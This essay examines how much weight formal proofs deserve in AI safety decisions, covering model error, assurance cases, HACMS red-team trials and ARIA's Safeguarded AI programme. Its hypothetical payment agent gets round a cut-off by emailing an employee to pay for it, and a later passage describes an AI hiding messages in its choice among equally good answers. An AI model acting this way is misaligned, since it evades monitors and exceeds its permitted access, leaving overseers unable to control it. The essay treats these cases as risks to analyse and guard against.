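A model that matched the system in March may not match it in September. The change can come from the AI system, from the rules or from the people who use it:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What should trigger a new check |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model, prompt or tool | Assumptions about what the AI does or can reach | Every such change, before release |
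| A patch to the surrounding code | The match between model and code | Every release |
| A new version of a bank's or supplier's interface | Assumptions about its replies and delays | A new version number or revised documentation |
| A new law or company policy | The requirement itself | Publication of the rule, before it takes effect |
| Users or fraudsters adapt | Numbers such as review times and fraud rates | A measured value outside the range in the proof |

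Some proofs still hold after some of these changes. The proof about the $500 spending cap covers any non-negative amount the agent might request, so it still holds with a new AI model, unless the new model also comes with another way to pay. A proof that relies on the AI's error rate needs new measurements every time.

Replaying an old model against recordings of patched software shows what the patch changed. When Dubray did this for the till, the model didn't match the recordings on six steps, exactly the ones the patch was meant to change. A mismatch on any other step would have pointed to an unintended change. The repaired design still needed to be checked again, and that check revealed that on some recovery paths the till recorded a partial payment before rejecting it.

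Changes at other companies are harder to notice. *HoldSpec* (2026), a formal model of how card payments reserve money, stores a link and an exact quotation from the payment provider's documentation for each assumption it makes about that provider. If the provider rewrites the quoted sentence, the team can find the assumption that depended on it. This does not help when the provider changes its software but not its documentation, so it is also worth repeating a few requests on the provider's test service.

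People's behaviour can change even when the software does not. Caseworkers who have come to trust the agent may read a little faster each month. An earlier calculation for the benefits agency assumed that reviews take 15 to 30 minutes, so it no longer applies once the typical review takes less than 15. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revising. The alarm's threshold expresses an assumption of the proof, so relaxing it changes the world model. Although relaxing the threshold until the alarm stops is easier than revising the model, the team should have to redo the proof first. In the meantime, the operator can keep the previous version running if the old proof still applies to it, or else restrict what the system may do.

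### Payments that no monitor records

A monitor tracks only the quantities someone chose to measure. Suppose the company times every cancellation and records every request from the agent to the bank. An alarm sounds, the agent loses access after 20 seconds, and no further request appears in the log. The agent then emails an employee, who makes the payment on its behalf. No monitor detects a problem, because none of them covers email and the model did not include the employee.

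The company can add email to the log once somebody has thought of it. Until then, its best chance of noticing the payment is through a record it keeps for another reason. The bank statement lists every payment, however it was made, so an accountant could find this one by comparing the statement with the approved orders. But if the accountant does that at the end of the month, it may be too late to recover the money.

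## How much weight a proof should carry in a safety decision

The agent that paid through an employee had a valid proof and monitors that worked as designed, but the money still left the account. Before switching on such an agent, the company has to judge how likely harm is, and it can answer only part of that question with a proof.

### One in a million plus two per cent

Let δ be the probability that the model is wrong, where "model" covers both the world model and the specification. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model is right. Then

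P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × (1 − δ) + P(harm | model wrong) × δ

The first conditional probability is at most ε and the second is at most 1, so

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 2 per cent, the bound is 2.0001 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from δ.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make the same argument about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

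Their example also shows that a wrong model need not lead to harm. If η is the probability of harm when the model is wrong, the bound becomes ε + δ × η. The company can therefore lower it in three ways, with very different results:

| Change | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None (ε = one in a million, δ = 2%, η = 1) | 2.0001% |
| A proof a thousand times tighter | 2.0000001% |
| Enough testing of the model to halve δ | 1.0001% |
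| A recovery plan that prevents nine in ten harms when the model is wrong | 0.2001% |

A tighter proof matters when ε is larger than δ, for instance if the proof only limits harm to 5 per cent and δ is 0.1 per cent. Engineers can also lower δ by basing the proof on more cautious assumptions, such as the wet road in the braking example.

Whether 2 per cent is acceptable depends on the stakes. If the agent can lose at most $10,000, a 2 per cent chance costs the company at most $200 on average. If a system could kill a million people, the same 2 per cent means up to 20,000 expected deaths, and improving ε would not change that. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and the same proof, a mistake in the model behind the proof exposes all of them at once.

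### Estimating the chance that the model is wrong

δ is a degree of belief, so no instrument can measure it, but there are ways to arrive at a defensible figure. Ord and colleagues split the question into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. They consider a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in a simple calculation reasonable, so ten such calculations are all correct about 99 per cent of the time. If the other two probabilities are 99.9 and 98 per cent, then

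1 − δ = 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.969

and δ is about 3.1 per cent. A proof checker raises the last factor almost to 1, which lowers δ to 2.1 per cent. It cannot lower it further.

Track records are another starting point for estimating how likely a specification is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and they treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. The record for formal specifications is worse. The audits of AI coding benchmarks found faults in 10 per cent of the entries in one case and almost half in another. Those specifications were not written for safety reviews, but the audits suggest that 2 per cent is optimistic for a specification nobody has tested. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based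 system* proposes a similar method for software, using the operating experience of comparable earlier systems.

An assessor can also consider how a verification might mislead. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists three ways, starting with the most serious: a formalization that does not mean what people think it means, a gap that no analysis covers, and, by far the least serious, an unsound prover. For a simple backup system, Rushby thinks careful work could justify a probability of about one in 10,000 for each of the first two and one in 100,000 for the prover.

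Those figures do not apply to most claims about AI harm. Rushby leaves out mistaken requirements, arguing that they would undermine the safety case for the whole system and not only the software. But he also says they seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. For an AI agent that deals with people, mistaken requirements probably make up most of δ.

### What testing adds to a proof

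Successful operation is evidence about δ too, and it combines with a proof in a surprising way. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than 50 of every 100,000 demands. They work out the worst failure rate consistent with that belief, before and after a run of tests without failures. They then repeat the calculation for an expert with the same overall confidence who also thinks it 90 per cent likely that the system has no faults at all:

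| Tests without failure | Worst case per 100,000 demands, no belief in perfection | Worst case, 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 85 | 40 |
| 100 | 54 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3 |

If we are 99 per cent confident that a system has no faults, the worst case within the remaining 1 per cent is that it always fails. Before any tests, our confidence does not help with that case. A few successful tests rule it out, and the confidence then makes a large difference. A proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that can justify believing a system has no faults, but a proof alone does not support even 90 per cent confidence, because the requirements must also be right.

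The calculation assumes that test cases occur as often as they would in real use and that the testers notice every failure. Both assumptions are plausible for a reactor's shutdown system but much less so for a purchasing agent, because fraudsters will choose cases the testers did not, and a fraud may go unnoticed for weeks. Even when both hold, testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. According to Rushby, demonstrating by testing alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours could take 114,000 years. This is a good reason both to want a proof and to doubt anyone who reports a δ of one in a billion.

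Such doubts affected the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software that would shut the reactor down was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it.

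A proof is especially useful for a simple backup of this kind. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to bound the failure rate of a complex system paired with a simple one that is "possibly perfect". If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, then, under their model, both fail on at most one demand in 100 million. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be unsafe because both systems may fail from the same cause, but their model multiplies by the chance that the simple system is imperfect, and a perfect system never fails. Both systems would still fail together if they shared a mistaken requirement.

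### Smith and Fetzer on models and machines

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected to relying on proofs because computers act on the world through models of it. A proof relates a program to a model, but no comparable theory relates the model to the world. Smith's example was the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which reported a massive Soviet missile attack in 1960. The radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought of when specifying the system.

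The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, so only observation can establish whether a particular machine behaves as the axioms describe.

Fetzer is right that a proof cannot establish with certainty what a machine will do next, but this gives little guidance because no other form of evidence can either. His argument therefore does not favour testing over proof. Rushby reports that most people in formal verification were unmoved because they already knew about these hazards, and he proposes reducing them to a level that suits the risk. In terms of the bound, Fetzer showed that δ is never zero, but in practice a safety decision depends on how large it is.

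Smith's argument is more useful because it shows where the large errors are. Checking the Thule software against its specification, by proof or testing, could not have revealed that the specification left out the moon.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious case for proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will get round any safeguard that has only passed tests, but that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They want critical machines to come with proofs, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro later said that a proof does not make security easy, but that a complex system without one is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit its flaws.

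This is a strong argument for closing every hole that a proof can close. It does not show that the remaining risk is small, because the same AI can look for situations in which the model is false. If such a situation exists and the AI finds it, η is close to 1. Rushby notes that human testers who try to break into secure systems already target the assumptions behind the proofs.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, doubts that anyone can build adequate models of the threats that matter. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers formally checked its onboard software for internal bugs, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human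 body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the research programme described below, replies that a model can be useful without being precise if it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. Ammann accepts that this method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

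The reply answers the objection about computing power better than the one about completeness. A check on cell entry covers one route to harm, but as Dickson points out, someone could also insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. And the check errs on the safe side only if biologists know every way a virus can enter a cell.

Omohundro's proposal avoids most of the biology by having a board of experts approve a list of safe sequences. The synthesiser would provably make nothing else. That theorem looks achievable because it is about a machine and a list. It would still be uncertain whether the board had judged correctly and whether someone could join permitted sequences into a forbidden one. Biologists can investigate both questions, so this is a much better use of proof than trying to prove harmlessness.

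Dickson also expected AI to help substantially only once it was superintelligent. This was too pessimistic for software, because AI models already write large numbers of proofs and build workable models of real programs. Modelling a human body or a society, which Dickson considered the hardest part, has not advanced comparably.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues more generally that after a proof relative to a world model, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that the time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. This criticism comes from the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software with random inputs, who favours formal verification as one method among several.

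A proof shifts the problem from checking a safety claim to checking the proof's assumptions, which is worthwhile if the assumptions are easier to check. To trust the $500 spending cap, the company has to check four assumptions about a bank account, which is much easier than predicting everything an AI agent might try to buy. A proof that a chatbot never misleads anyone would require a model of its readers, and building that model is harder than testing the chatbot. The objection that proofs merely move the problem therefore applies to only some proposals, and a reviewer can make this comparison for each one.

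Ammann's other reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions, and that in this one they are at least written down. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Critics complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, because a verified controller protects the electricity grid it runs but does not restrain an AI system that someone else runs without a verifier.

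A capable AI might also manipulate people through its answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is correct and the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between answering and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, though. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry ten bits, and a long series of schedules can carry a message. Ammann allows for limiting this information instead of banning it. But the proposal restricts only what the AI can communicate through its choice of answer, and a uniquely correct answer to a badly specified problem can still do harm.

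### Attacking a helicopter in flight

The most striking practical evidence for proofs comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles using formal methods, and a Red Team of professional hackers tried to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the trials. At the start, the Red Team had six weeks and full access to the source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and could take over a small quadcopter in mid-flight.

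The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any command without valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks and could not break in. In the next phase, the Red Team received full control of one part of the onboard computer, which ran unverified camera software. The seL4 kernel separated this part from the flight controls. The Red Team destroyed the camera software but could not get out of that part or disturb the flight. DARPA (2025) says that the team later repeated this experiment on a Boeing helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and that the attack failed again.

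The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved. It credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, most of which the programme had excluded, some arose because users misunderstood what a tool guaranteed, and some were in the specifications. One aircraft could leave the area it was supposed to stay in, and the testers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its braking was poorly modelled.

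DARPA writes that the helicopter's system has still not been hacked. Both accounts may be true, since Draper Laboratory does not say which aircraft left its area. But someone who read only DARPA's account would miss the faults that matter most for judging δ.

The trials also cannot show how much the proofs contributed, because the researchers changed the programming language, added authentication and separated components at the same time, and nobody built an equally careful version without proofs. The testers could attack only remotely, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct.

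A study of compilers comes closer to a controlled comparison. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. Its bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. The group found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages of compilation after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler had bugs in those stages.

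This and the study of verified distributed systems, which found no bugs in the verified protocols, are good evidence that proofs remove the faults they cover. The remaining faults tend to be in the specification, the assumptions and the unverified code. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* therefore overstates the benefit by saying that formal methods eliminate the need for debugging. The evidence also comes entirely from software and machines, so it supports a small ε but gives no reason to expect a small δ where harm depends on people.

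### ARIA's change of course

The Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the British research agency ARIA, is the largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", a program that checks the AI's proposed actions before they take effect.

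In November 2025 the agency dropped a central part of the plan, a team that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its verification tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million to the tools and widened their purpose to include software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

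Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 adds the political reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and the thesis cites HACMS as evidence that the approach works in principle.

Critics would be partly right to see this as a retreat to the kind of verification they had always supported. But the change is weak evidence about whether world models of complex domains are possible. The programme's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the state of politics. It did not report trying and failing to build such models, and it still hopes to extend its methods to energy, medical devices and epidemiology.

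The thesis largely agrees with the critics about what people must trust when they rely on a proof. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme funds tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds work on institutions, including how affected groups could deliberate over acceptable risk and how a regulator could know that a proof applies to the system under review. Dickson had raised this last problem, which the thesis treats as still open.

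### A proof inside an assurance case

Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already have a format for combining a proof with other evidence, called an *assurance case*. It is a structured argument, with evidence and recorded doubts, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter version in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their version breaks a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states why the smaller claims together imply the main one. Objections, called defeaters, go into the case alongside the claims they challenge. The developers must answer each defeater, change the system, or leave the defeater on record as a residual doubt.

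For the payment agent, the main claim might be that no money leaves the account through the agent more than 60 seconds after an alarm. The doubts in this example are invented:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded objection | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the company requires | Two independent translations and the payments manager's own examples | A transfer scheduled before the alarm may still go out | 1% |
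| The modelled software satisfies the formula, given the assumptions | Machine-checked proof | The checker may have a bug | 0.01% |
| The model matches the code | Replayed logs | The logs contain few failures | 1% |
| The bank acts on a cancellation in time | Daily timed tests | A delay may begin between tests | 3% |
| The agent has no other way to cause a payment | Comparison of bank statements with approved orders | The agent can email employees | 5% |

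*Assurance 2.0* gives two ways to combine such figures. If the claims are independent and together imply the main one, their confidences can be multiplied, which here leaves a doubt of 9.7 per cent. Adding the doubts gives a more cautious 10.01 per cent and does not require independence. The sum is safer if the same AI wrote the formula, the model and the tests, because one misunderstanding could then affect several rows.

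The proof addresses one of the five sources of doubt. Without it, the company might have been 20 per cent doubtful about its software, and its total doubt would have been 30 per cent. The proof therefore reduced the total greatly, but a better proof could remove only another hundredth of a percentage point, while blocking the agent's email to employees could remove up to five points.

A reviewer should use these figures to find the weakest part of one case, not to compare two cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the method to a case that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities, points out that every additional claim lowers the overall confidence. A more thorough case can therefore look worse. If the company had never thought of the email route and had left out the last row, its total doubt would have been 5.01 per cent for the same agent. Bloomfield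 and Rushby later argued that no single measurement can express confidence, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recounts. They recommend looking separately at the support for a case, the objections to it and the doubts that remain.

### What to ask for before relying on a verified claim

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the observation that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. Before a verified claim counts in a safety decision, a reviewer should ask the developer for:

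1. One sentence in ordinary language that names the exact version of the system, the harm, the conditions of use and the period covered.
2. The theorem, its definitions and its axioms, with everything needed to rerun the check on a separate computer.
3. A list of every environment assumption, with the evidence for it and what happens if it is false.
4. Examples that the specification accepts and rejects, including some from people who will use the system or could be harmed by it.
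5. The results of an attack on the assumptions by people who did not write them and who had enough time and access to succeed.
6. The unresolved doubts, ranked by how much each adds to the risk, with an explanation of any numbers.
7. A monitor and a fallback for each assumption that could stop being true, and the name of whoever has to act within the recovery window.
8. The changes that would make the proof out of date, and who has the authority to switch the system off when one occurs.

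If a developer can supply only the theorem and its proof, the reviewer has an ε but no basis for estimating δ. The decision should then rest on the evidence available without the proof.
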